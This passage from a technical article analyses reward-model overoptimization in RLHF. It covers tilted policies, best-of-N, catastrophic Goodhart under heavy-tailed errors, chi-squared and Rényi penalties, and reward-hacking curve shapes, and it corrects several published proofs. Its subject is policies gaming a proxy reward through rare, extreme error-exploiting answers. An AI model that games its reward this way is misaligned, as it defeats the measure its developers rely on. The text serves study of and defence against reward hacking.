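The tilting model also has trouble explaining the reinforcement learning curves. The function m depends on the base policy, the proxy and the gold reward, but not on the optimizer. Best-of-N and an exact tilt against the same proxy therefore share one m, and their gold curves should look much alike over the range of scores both reach. But the measured curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning differed a great deal when plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, and needed more of it to reach its peak and to overoptimize.

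Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more similar when plotted against proxy reward, as a shared m would suggest, though not identical. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, then reached a higher gold peak. The wider spread of a tilted policy could explain the larger gap, but it would also lower the peak, so the unpenalized PPO runs did not follow the tilted path.

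### The logarithmic form near zero KL

The formula for reinforcement learning can't describe an exact tilt at small KL. The slope of d · (α − β_fit · ln d) with respect to d is α − β_fit − β_fit · ln d, which goes to infinity as d approaches zero. For the tilt, the gold gain starts as κ_gr · λ and d starts as σλ/√2, so the initial slope is

√2 · κ_gr/σ = √2 · ρ · σ_g

where ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward under the base policy and σ_g is the standard deviation of gold reward. This is finite. With the gold variance scaled to one, it can't exceed √2, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.71.

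The problem extends to policies other than the tilt. If gold reward isn't heavy-tailed, the ceiling derived earlier limits any policy's gain to about σ_g√(2D) at small KL. Any curve whose slope in √D is infinite at zero exceeds this limit.

Gao and colleagues noted that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin, because its slope there is infinite, and wrote that ideally every form would have a finite slope. They tried two alternatives. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) gives a slope of α at zero, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing ln d with a power of d also gives a finite slope but adds a third constant, and the best fits had small exponents, which make the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic form. They kept the logarithm because it predicted the rest of the curve well with two constants.

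The formula was a reasonable choice for the data available. With the invented values α = 0.5 and β_fit = 0.2, it peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 0.90. If gold scores are normal, it exceeds the ceiling only below about 0.0001 nats, which is too small a KL to matter in a plot. If the conditional mean bends down more and more gently at high scores, an exact tilt could stay close to the formula over many nats. The fit therefore doesn't rule out the tilting model, but the formula can't be the model's exact law.

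### What the fitted constants mean

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen in several ways. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy contains noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky noise. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy's relation to what people want breaks down outside the range in which it was learned. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, and a reward model trained only on that range may keep rewarding length beyond it.

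Gao and colleagues measured regressional Goodhart as the difference between the proxy's slope and α, and attributed β_fit mostly to extremal Goodhart. The quadratic case roughly supports this for best-of-N. The tilted proxy curve has a slope of √2σ in d, and the gold curve starts with a slope of √2 · bσ. The gold slope is smaller by a fraction 1 − b, which is the share lost to noise in the linear case. β_fit = 2cσ² is zero when m is linear.

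This reading is less reliable when the scores aren't normal. The small-KL formula for gold reward contains κ3, so a proxy whose scores have a long lower tail gives a positive β_fit even when m is straight. With m(r) = r, σ = 1 and a skewness of −0.5, the gold curve starts as d · (1.41 − 0.17d), and the proxy curve is identical. Skewness of this size is realistic, since Aouad and colleagues found values between −0.75 and −0.22 in the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts.

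Gao and colleagues found that the best-of-N proxy scores were slightly concave in d. Normally distributed scores would be slightly convex, so the proxy's upper tail was probably somewhat lighter than a normal distribution's. But β_fit was much lower for the proxy curves than for the gold curves, so most of the fall in gold reward came from the relation between gold and proxy, as the extremal reading requires. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that independent errors with light tails cause no such fall, and they also attribute the fall in gold reward to errors that depend on the true reward.

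For reinforcement learning, the interpretation of α fails for a simpler reason. Since ln 1 = 0, α in the logarithmic form is the fitted gold gain at a KL of 1 nat. If KL were measured in bits, α would be the gain at 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, which is a different point on the same curve. The difference between this α and the proxy's α therefore also depends on the unit, so it can't be the amount of noise in the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that one value of α worked for every proxy size in the reinforcement learning fits, so the fitted curves all pass through the same point at 1 nat. This doesn't show that the proxies were equally noisy. When a commenter on their post objected that Goodhart effects shouldn't separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that part of the regressional kind can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

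### Retraining the reward model along the way

Gao and colleagues also used the logarithmic form to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh preference data during training. They assumed that the constants stay the same after each retraining and that √KL adds up across rounds. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds of d/k then gives

gold gain = d · (α − β_fit · ln d + β_fit · ln k)

Each round starts again on the steep part of the curve, so splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β_fit · d · ln k to the gain. With the invented constants above, splitting the distance to the peak into ten rounds would raise the gain from 0.90 to 2.96.

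The assumption that √KL adds across rounds is exact when every round tilts toward the same normally distributed score, because the values of λ add and √KL is proportional to λ. But retraining is meant to change the reward model, so the scores should differ between rounds. If two rounds tilt toward independent normal scores, the KLs add instead. Two rounds of 4 nats each then end 8 nats from the base policy, while the formula gives 16 and so overstates how far the policy has moved.

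The extra gain also grows without limit as k increases, because shorter rounds stay closer to zero distance, where the slope grows without limit. Gao and colleagues said that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, since the formula should break down below some minimum distance. Under the same assumptions, the quadratic form gives a bounded gain. Splitting the distance into k rounds divides β_fit by k, so the total gain approaches α · d as k increases, which is the gold curve's initial straight line.

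## Independent errors and heavy tails: the results of 2024

The quadratic example in the previous section assumed the fall in gold reward through its choice of the conditional mean m. A more neutral starting point is a proxy reward r = g + e, where the error e is independent of the gold reward g under the base policy. For example, the reward model might give extra points for a formatting habit that appears equally often in good and bad answers.

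### How the tilt acts on gold and error

For independent g and e, the average of exp(λg) · exp(λe) is the product of the two averages. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the cumulant generating function of the proxy splits:

K(λ) = K_g(λ) + K_e(λ)

The weight exp(λr) splits in the same way, into one factor for g and one for e. Gold reward and error therefore stay independent under the tilted policy, and each follows its own tilted distribution. This gives

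E_πλ[g] = K_g'(λ)

D = [λK_g'(λ) − K_g(λ)] + [λK_e'(λ) − K_e(λ)]

Expected gold reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of gold reward under πλ, so it never falls, whatever the distribution of the errors, as long as the tilted policy exists. In the formula for D, the first bracket is the smallest KL needed to reach this much gold reward, and the second is the additional KL that increases only the error.

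Suppose g and e are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. At a KL of 8 nats, g and e each account for 4 nats, the proxy gain is 5.66 and the gold gain is 2.83. Tilting toward g directly would give a gold gain of 4 at the same KL.

The KL can be split much less evenly. Let g be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with a base success rate of 10%, and let e again be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Reaching 90% success requires λ = 4.39. The useful part of the KL is 1.76 nats, as in the binary case without errors, and the errors account for another 9.66 nats.

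The error terms don't appear in the formula for gold reward, so two reward models with the same g but different independent errors give the same gold reward at the same β. The noisier model reaches that reward at a higher KL. Its errors therefore make the plot of gold reward against KL much worse but don't change the plot against β.

### Heavy-tailed proxies

The factorization requires that a tilted policy exist, and none exists when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, exp(tx) times the probability of a score above x goes to infinity as x grows. This means the probability shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. In their first theorem, they prove that if the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence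 from the base policy below ε.

The proof builds the distribution explicitly. Pick a number c and a threshold t. Scale up the probability of all scores above t by one common factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. The scores above t contribute at least t · c/t = c to the average. Their contribution to the KL is at most

(c/t) · ln(1/P(r > t))

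where P is the base-policy probability. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this cost goes to zero as t increases while the contribution to the reward stays at c or more.

Take scores of at least 1 for which the share of base-policy answers above t is 1/t³. The base average is 1.5. With c = 10:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Expected proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest possible change in gold reward |
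|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the most that average gold reward can change in either direction, √(2D) standard deviations, assuming that gold reward is normally distributed under the base policy. This limit holds for any relation between proxy and gold. In the last row, the policy has raised the average proxy reward elevenfold, but its average gold reward can differ from the base policy's by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues gave the name catastrophic Goodhart to this outcome, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the gold reward is no better than without optimization. Their conclusion requires light-tailed gold reward, because a tiny KL also allows large changes in a heavy-tailed gold reward, including large losses.

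None of these policies is a tilted policy, because a tilt multiplies probabilities by exp(λr), which keeps growing with the score, while this construction multiplies them by one constant above t and another below it. The penalized objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty. With c = 1,000 and t = 10⁹, for example, the expected reward is about 1,500 at a KL of 0.00005 nats, so a penalty with β = 100 subtracts only 0.005. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presents the same theorems, states that the objective is unbounded.

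Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from distributions of scores to language models. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so any reweighting of whole answers can be produced by some choice of next-token probabilities. The resulting policy would be hard to detect by sampling, because in the last row of the table it behaves like the base policy except in about one answer in 100,000.

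Probabilists and financial modelers knew about the underlying difficulty before 2024. In *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, Dey and Juneja (2012) looked for the distribution with a prescribed mean that is closest in KL to a given market model. They found that no closest distribution exists when the model follows a power law and the prescribed mean is higher than the model's own, because distributions with that mean can be arbitrarily close to the model in KL.

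Kwa and colleagues accept that an unbounded objective doesn't determine which policy training would find. They describe the low-KL policies as one family of high-performing policies, and think reward and KL are more likely to both go to infinity, which might let gold reward grow too. They expect a worse outcome if training holds the KL at a fixed target, because the most efficient way to raise the proxy is then to make rare reward hacks more extreme.

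### Light tails are not enough

Their fourth theorem covers the favorable case, in which the optimal policy's gold reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero. It assumes that g and e are independent and light-tailed, that g has no upper bound, and that the distribution of r is continuous.

The paper's definition of heavy tails makes an exponential distribution light-tailed, so exponential scores give a simple test. Let g be exponential with rate 2, which has a mean of 0.5, and let e be exponential with rate 1, which has a mean of 1. Then

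K_g(λ) = −ln(1 − λ/2), so expected gold reward = 1/(2 − λ)

K_e(λ) = −ln(1 − λ), so expected error = 1/(1 − λ)

The tilted policy exists only for λ < 1, that is, for β above 1, as with exponential proxy scores alone.

| β | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL spent on gold | KL spent on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
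| 1.1 | 11.9 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 7.60 |
| 1.01 | 102 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 95.4 |

As β falls to 1, the proxy reward diverges, but the gold reward rises only from 0.5 to 1. At β = 1 and below, no optimal policy exists, so the limit in the theorem is undefined. Policies can then reach any value of the penalized objective by tilting only the errors and leaving gold reward at 0.5. They can also lower gold reward and make up for it with more error, so the objective doesn't determine what happens to gold reward. If the two rates are swapped, gold reward diverges as β approaches 1 and the expected error stays below 1. In both cases, the component with the heavier exponential tail accounts for nearly all of the increase in proxy reward as β approaches 1.

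The proof has two errors. It defines the tilted policy for every β without checking that the average of exp(r/β) is finite, and its last step assumes the gold reward's limit is infinite, which is the claim being proved. Kwa and colleagues kept both the statement and the proof in the version in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings.

The theorem becomes correct with a stronger condition, which Kwa and colleagues do not state: K(λ) must be finite for every λ > 0. Since K is the sum of K_g and K_e, both of these must then be finite too. K_g is convex and zero at λ = 0, so its slope at λ is at least K_g(λ)/λ. Keeping only the answers with gold reward of at least M in the average gives K_g(λ) ≥ λM + ln P(g ≥ M). Together,

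E_πλ[g] = K_g'(λ) ≥ M + ln P(g ≥ M)/λ

As λ grows, the last term vanishes, so gold reward eventually exceeds any number below M. If gold reward has no upper bound, this holds for every M. The condition covers any error whose tail falls faster than every exponential, including normal and bounded errors.

### Keeping only the top answers

Kwa and colleagues also analyzed a simpler kind of optimization that keeps only answers with a proxy score above a threshold t. Here their theorem for light tails does require the error's tail to fall faster than any exponential, which excludes the example above. The condition is needed because, in that example, an answer's gold reward conditional on a high total score approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same limit as for the tilted policy.

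The result is worse for heavy-tailed errors. If e is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and g has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average gold reward of answers scoring above t returns to the base policy's average as t goes to infinity. This happens because very high scores almost always come from large errors, which are independent of quality.

When the errors are independent, moderate thresholds raise gold reward, so under heavy-tailed errors gold reward first rises and then falls back as the threshold increases. Overoptimization therefore occurs even though gold and error are independent and no tilted policy exists. Gold reward can also fall without heavy tails. Let g be 0 or 1 and e be 0 or 10, all equally likely and independent. Keeping scores g + e of at least 1 gives an average gold reward of 2/3, while keeping scores of at least 10 gives 1/2. The tilted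 policy has no such drop, because its gold reward is K_g'(λ), which never decreases as λ grows. Independence thus guarantees that gold reward never falls under exponential tilting, but not under other ways of selecting high scores.

### Finite sets of answers

In practice, the set of possible answers is finite, so the scores of a language model's answers can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range.

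One extreme answer is enough to see the effect. Suppose the base policy's average score is 0 and it has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that scores 100. Raising this chance to 2% adds 2 to the expected proxy reward. The KL is

0.02 · ln(0.02/10⁻⁶) + 0.98 · ln(0.98) = 0.198 − 0.020 = 0.18 nats

A normal distribution of scores with a standard deviation of 1 would need 2 nats for the same gain.

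Dividing an answer's score by ln(1/p), where p is its base probability, gives the reward per nat of KL divergence from always choosing that answer. For this answer the ratio is 100/13.8 = 7.2. If scores are normally distributed, the ratio is only about 0.39 at 4 standard deviations, a score that one answer in 31,600 exceeds, and it decreases farther into the tail. A tail is heavy if the ratio keeps growing farther out. In a finite set of answers the ratio eventually stops growing, but the tilted policy still moves to the extreme answer once β drops to about that answer's ratio.

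To see the effect on gold reward when errors are independent, suppose gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a stray string appears in one answer in a million, regardless of quality, and adds 100 to the answer's score without affecting its quality.

| β | Answers with the string | Gold gain | KL spent on gold | KL spent on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
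| 5 | 99.8% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 13.8 |

The gold gain at each β is the same as it would be without the string, but at a fixed KL it can be much smaller. At 10 nats, Ziegler and colleagues' higher target, the tilted policy gains only 0.15 in gold reward, compared with 4.47 without the string. The error can account for at most ln(10⁶) = 13.8 nats of KL, though, so further KL goes toward gold reward again. At 20 nats the gold gain is 3.5, compared with 6.3 without the string.

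Any heavy-tailed independent error with a cap on its size behaves similarly. At every fixed β, raising the cap pushes the KL toward infinity but leaves gold reward at K_g'(1/β). If training holds the KL at a target, λ must shrink as the cap rises, and the gold gain falls to zero. Both results agree with the guesses Kwa and colleagues made about the uncapped problem, that a fixed KL target would probably leave gold reward near the base policy's and that a fixed penalty might let it grow.

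### Why light-tailed reward models still overoptimize

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared light-tailed. Using a text that they found by direct search 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They therefore attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues measured to dependent errors. Policies optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike, so the answers with the largest errors would also be worse.

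They also mention that a better search might uncover heavy tails in the open models, or that the OpenAI reward models of 2022 might have had heavy-tailed errors. The second possibility is unlikely for the range that Gao and colleagues measured, because a heavy tail would have bent their best-of-N proxy curve upward, but the curve bent slightly downward. Their largest N was 60,000, so their data don't cover answers much rarer than one in 60,000.

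Real errors are rarely independent of gold reward, so a weaker condition would be useful. Kwa and colleagues show by example that an error averaging zero at every level of gold reward isn't enough to make gold reward grow without limit, even when both are light-tailed. In their example, gold reward g is standard normal, and the error e is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when g lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. High scores then come almost entirely from answers with g in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of gold reward under a rising threshold as 0, but it is 1, because answers with g near 1 need the smallest error to pass, and with a normal error that advantage grows with the threshold. The corrected limit is still finite, so the example still supports their conclusion.

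El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a related conclusion about tails. They study the correlation between the goal and the measure as optimization of the measure increases. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Catastrophic Goodhart, where gold reward returns to the base policy's level, is closer to the weak kind. With independent errors, the exact tilt can't produce the strong kind, because its gold reward never falls.

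### Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence

KL measures an answer's divergence by the logarithm of π(y)/π0(y), so making a rare answer thousands of times more likely costs little if it stays rare. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ_y (π(y) − π0(y))²/π0(y) = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1

Raising the probability of the answer with a score of 100 from one in a million to 2% gives a KL divergence of 0.18 nats and a χ² divergence of 400. In the power-law example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 nats to 0.0003 but increases the χ² divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

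Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed χ² as a replacement for KL in RLHF. Their proofs rest on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any score, here the gold reward with standard deviation σ_g under the base policy, the gain is

E_π[g] − E_π0[g] = E_π0[(g − mean) · (π/π0 − 1)] ≤ σ_g · √χ²

The inequality holds because the average square of the second factor is exactly χ². It applies to every policy and requires a finite variance but not a finite average of exp(λg), so it holds for most heavy-tailed distributions. Gold reward also can't fall by more than σ_g√χ². The same bound holds for the proxy, so a policy with a small χ² can't have a huge proxy reward. In the power-law example, where the standard deviation is 0.87, a policy with χ² = 1 gains at most 0.87.

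A limit on the size of the change doesn't show that gold reward improves. For that, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and gold have a correlation ρ > 0 over the base policy's answers, and prove that

(gold gain)/σ_g ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

for every policy, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy. Any policy that makes the right side positive has a higher gold reward than the base policy. The errors can have any dependence on g. The right side may never become positive, though, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound can't detect it. The guarantee is also weak when the correlation is low: its size is at most about √χ² · ρ/2 for small ρ.

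The χ² penalty also changes the path that the optimal policy follows. Maximizing E_π[r] − γ · χ²(π‖π0) with a Lagrange multiplier for the total probability gives

π(y) = π0(y) · (1 + (r(y) − mean)/(2γ))

as long as no weight is negative. The reweighting is linear in the score where the KL penalty's is exponential. Gold reward then rises by Cov_π0(g, r)/(2γ). The covariance is the base policy's and doesn't change as the penalty relaxes, so if it is positive, the gold gain grows steadily until the lowest-scoring answers reach zero probability.

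In the three-answer example with gold scores of 0, 1 and −1, the exponential tilt raises gold reward from 0.200 to at most 0.2215. Under the χ² penalty, gold reward reaches 0.429 at γ = 0.175, where the policy never gives A and gives B 71% of the time and C 29%. As γ falls further, the policy moves from B to C and gold reward drops, to 0.25 at γ = 0.1. Changing β can't raise the peak of the gold curve, but changing the kind of penalty can, because the policy then passes through different distributions between the base policy and the top-scoring answer. With other scores, the exponential tilt could reach the higher peak.

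In experiments, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, and chose the best coefficient for each penalty. The median true reward over five seeds was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs across seeds (0.27), so the experiment gives clear evidence that a penalty helps but only weak evidence that χ² is better. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

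KL and χ² belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which depend on an order α:

D_α(π‖π0) = ln(E_π0[(π/π0)^α]) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α → 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Higher orders penalize large ratios more. Dey and Juneja used an equivalent family in 2012 to fix their problem with power-law models. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for scores whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), with θ below 1. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model through chosen tokens, higher orders kept proxy and gold reward better aligned than KL did. An order of 2 isn't enough if the scores have infinite variance, because the Cauchy–Schwarz bound then fails.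 Heavier tails require higher orders.

The limit α → ∞ caps the ratio π(y)/π0(y) itself, which *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests as one remedy. If no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as before, the one-in-a-million answer appears at most once in 10,000 answers and adds at most 0.01 to the expected reward. The post's other remedy is to bound the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can itself misspecify the reward when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, clipping a stock-trading agent's profits would remove its incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

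Stronger penalties also discourage good answers that are rare under the base policy. A policy that always gives one answer with base probability p has a χ² divergence of 1/p − 1. For a correct solution that the base policy finds once in a thousand attempts, this is 999, compared with a KL of 6.9 nats. A bad answer with the same base probability gets the same penalty, so χ² can't discourage a rare exploit without also discouraging an equally rare correct solution.

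## How often the gold curve can turn

If a gold curve has a single peak, a developer can lower β until gold reward starts to fall and then stop. If gold reward can fall and later recover, a developer who does this may stop far short of the best policy. Khalaf and colleagues stated a theorem in 2025 that, as optimization gets stronger, gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which would rule out a recovery after a rise and a fall. The theorem is false as stated, but it becomes true with an added condition on how gold reward depends on the proxy.

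### The 2025 theorem

Khalaf and colleagues study methods that draw answers from the base policy and use the proxy to choose among them. They use percentiles u between 0 and 1 instead of raw proxy scores, so gold reward becomes a function of u, and this function plays the role of the conditional mean m. A single number θ sets the strength of the method, for example n in best-of-n or λ in an exact tilt. Raising θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL.

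They define reward hacking as occurring when some value θ† gives more gold reward than every larger θ, and they call the largest such value the hacking threshold. But once gold reward starts falling permanently, every later value also meets this condition, so they must mean the smallest such value, which is where the gold curve peaks. Their formulas for the threshold do give this peak.

The theorem covers every bounded gold reward and puts two conditions on the method. When θ increases, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one must increase with the score. The rate at which the log-probability changes with θ must also increase with the score. Best-of-n and the exact tilt satisfy both conditions. Khalaf and colleagues then use the slope of m at the two ends of the percentile scale to sort gold curves into four regimes:

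| Regime | Gold reward | Slope of m at u = 0 | Slope of m at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The table allows a proxy that never causes reward hacking, although the theorem's title calls reward hacking inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case, a proxy that equals gold reward plus a constant. Adding the constant changes every score but not the ranking, so best-of-n can't lower gold reward however large n is.

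### Two experiments

Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and used a reward model's scores as the gold reward. The proxy reward matched the gold reward except among the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of summaries, where they reversed the order, so that the best summaries in that group got its lowest proxy scores. They measured gold reward as the chance that the selected summary beats a random one by at least 10%.

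As n grew, the proxy reward of best-of-n kept rising, while its gold reward rose and then fell. The experiment also included soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), so a small λ makes the choice nearly random. With the best λ, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward, even when the reversal affected only the top 5%. The design guarantees a single peak, because gold reward rises with the proxy up to the cutoff and falls beyond it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether other proxies could produce more turns.

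The other experiment used trained proxies. The gold reward came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues used it to label pairs of answers, then trained small reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 of these pairs. They trained half of the proxies on clean labels and the other half on data with 25% of the labels corrupted. With four random seeds for each setting, this made 32 proxies, each of which scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

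Reward hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Some proxies lowered gold reward from the start, so the base policy was the best choice. In a few cases, gold reward fell or stayed flat at small and moderate n and then rose suddenly at large n. Khalaf and colleagues named this pattern reward grokking and left its causes to later work. In these runs, a proxy that looks harmful at n = 50 may help at n = 1,000, but the evidence at large n depends on very few answers, because at n = 1,000 the selected answer usually comes from the top dozen or so of the 12,600 answers to a prompt.

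### A gold curve that turns twice

Let gold reward be 1 for answers with a proxy percentile between 0.6 and 0.8, 2 for answers above 0.999, and 0 for all others. This function is bounded and never negative, so it meets the theorem's conditions. Tilting toward the percentile gives:

| λ | KL (nats) | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
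| 50 | 2.91 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 7.52 | 1.99 |

As λ increases, the policy first moves toward the good answers between 0.6 and 0.8, then past them into a range of worthless answers, and finally reaches the excellent answers at the top. Gold reward peaks near λ = 3, falls to a minimum of 0.055 near λ = 23, and passes its earlier peak at λ ≈ 143, where the KL divergence is about 4 nats. Gold reward under best-of-n also turns twice, going from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.30 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 21 and 1.26 at n = 1,000.

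The error is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the gold curve as the average of m(u) · ψ(u, θ), where ψ is the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with θ. At each θ, ψ is negative for low scores and positive for high ones. Since m is never negative, the product m · ψ changes sign only once. They then apply a theorem of Karlin, which limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as θ increases. But the product isn't fixed, because the score at which ψ changes sign increases with θ. For the tilt, that score is the policy's average score at that θ.

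The proof also uses only one property of m, that it is never negative. Adding a constant makes any bounded gold reward non-negative without changing the shape of the curve, so the proof would rule out a second turn no matter how the gold and proxy rewards are related.

The table of regimes also misclassifies the example that Khalaf and colleagues use to illustrate reward hacking, a gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Its slope is zero at u = 0 and negative at u = 1, so the table classifies it as an immediate decline. But their own formula for best-of-n gives a gold reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.32 at n = 80, a rise followed by a fall, which is reward hacking. Whether a tilted policy's gold reward rises or falls at first depends on the covariance of gold and proxy over all of the base policy's answers, not on the slope of m among the worst ones. The slope of m at u = 1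 does determine the final direction, as long as it isn't zero.

The mistake also affects HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing θ. HedgeTune estimates the slope of the gold curve from answers with both proxy and gold scores, then searches for a value of θ where the slope is zero. If the curve turns twice, the search can return the trough instead of the peak. In the example above, it could return λ = 23, where gold reward is lowest. Estimating gold reward over a range of θ and choosing the θ with the highest estimate avoids this. Khalaf and colleagues already warn that their guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n.

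### A condition that works

The gold curve of an exact tilt has at most one turn if m rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. A function that only rises or only falls also qualifies. The proof uses Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial. Pick any level c and write x for exp(λ). The tilted gold reward minus c has the same sign as

Σ_y π0(y) · (m(r(y)) − c) · x^r(y)

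This is a polynomial in x, except that the exponents are scores and need not be whole numbers. Descartes' rule still holds in that case, so the sum changes sign at most as many times as its coefficients do when listed in order of score. If the sum and the coefficients change sign the same number of times, their signs also come in the same order.

If m rises and then falls, the coefficients can go from negative to positive to negative, but never from positive to negative to positive. The gold curve therefore can't fall and then rise, because it would be above some level, then below it, then above it again. It either moves in one direction or has a single peak.

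The same proof covers best-of-n, because best-of-n is also an exact exponential tilt. Under best-of-n, an answer at percentile u has density n · u^(n−1), which is proportional to exp((n − 1) · ln u). This is a tilt toward ln u with λ = n − 1.

By the same rule, the gold curve can cross any level at most as many times as m does for other shapes of m. However, turns in m don't always produce turns in the curve. If the proxy is gold reward plus an independent error, the tilted gold reward never falls, even if m does.

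*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a formula for m in this case. When gold reward is 0 or 1, the log odds that an answer with score s is good equal the base-policy log odds plus ln p(s − 1) − ln p(s), where p is the density of the error. A good answer reaches a score of s if its error is s − 1, and a bad answer if its error is s, so the last two terms compare how common those errors are.

In one example, a base policy gives good answers half of the time, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer in a thousand, good or bad, gets an extra 10 points of error. At a score of 5, 99% of answers are good. At a score of 7, only 3% are, because nearly all of these answers have the extra 10 points, and bad answers with the extra points are more likely than good ones to score near 7. At a score of 12, the share rises to 82%. Although m turns twice, the share of good answers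 under the exact tilt rises steadily with λ.

Averaging over prompts can add turns. Suppose gold reward on one prompt is 2 for percentiles between 0.6 and 0.8 and 0 elsewhere, while on another it is 4 above 0.999 and 0 elsewhere. Each prompt's m satisfies the condition, so each curve has at most one turn. The average of the two gold rewards is the gold reward in the counterexample, so the average curve turns twice if both prompts use the same λ. The 800-prompt curves of Khalaf and colleagues could therefore turn more than once even if every prompt's curve turned only once.

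### A proxy that is right up to a cutoff

The condition holds in a simple example where the reward model works well on ordinary answers and fails on extreme ones. Let the proxy scores be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let all scores be measured in units of σ. Gold reward equals proxy reward up to a cutoff τ, and above τ it falls by k points for every point that proxy reward rises. The tilt shifts the distribution of scores up by σλ without changing its spread.

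A small upward shift raises the gold reward of answers below the cutoff and lowers that of answers above it, k times as fast. Gold reward therefore peaks when a share 1/(1 + k) of the policy's answers lies above the cutoff, which gives

σλ at peak = τ + Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + k))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding score of a standard normal distribution. The KL at the peak is half the square of this number. It depends on the base policy's share of answers above the cutoff and on k:

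| Base-policy answers above the cutoff | KL at peak, k = 0.25 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 3.09 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 5.02 | 2.71 | 1.36 |
| 0.1% | 7.73 | 4.77 | 2.92 |

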